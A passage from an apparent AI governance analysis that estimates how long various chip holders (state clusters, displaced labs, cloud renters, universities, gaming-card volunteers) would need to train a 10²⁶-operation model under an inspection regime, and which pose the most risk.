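| Mistral's Blackwell cluster | 35,000 | 16 weeks |
| Voltage Park, or Germany's JUPITER | 24,000 | 23 weeks |
| Volunteers with gaming cards | 4,000 | 2.7 years |
| Princeton's H100s | 300 | 36 years |
| Largest unregistered group | 16 | 670 years |

Per chip, a state's hidden cluster matters most, because its chips would probably sit together, the state could assign experienced researchers to them, and nobody would be checking what they computed. Smuggled chips would matter as much if someone gathered them, but some of the roughly 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates had reached China by the end of 2025 went to buyers of small lots.

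The displaced laboratories come next. They have experienced staff and the best-connected clusters in the world. Inspectors would know where every large cluster was, so the danger would come mainly from a government that expelled the inspectors or let its national champion keep working.

Large clouds also matter because customers can rent their chips. A customer who rents 43,000 connected chips for three months gets the same training capacity as one who owns them, without spending two years building a data center. At $17,000 a year per H100e, the rent would be about $180 million. The danger from a cloud's chips therefore depends on whether the company checks its customers, and customers with something to hide would go to the least careful company.

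Older chips matter more than their prices suggest. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025, including the top seven, mainly used chips of the H100's generation. An outsider aiming for a fixed 10²⁶ operations could keep using these chips after frontier developers had moved on to newer ones.

Chips in universities and small firms matter much less, and gaming cards least of all, because most of these chips will never work together on the same model. The university figure is the most likely to change. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, and the gains carry over to small runs, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Princeton's 300 H100s could do that in about four months.
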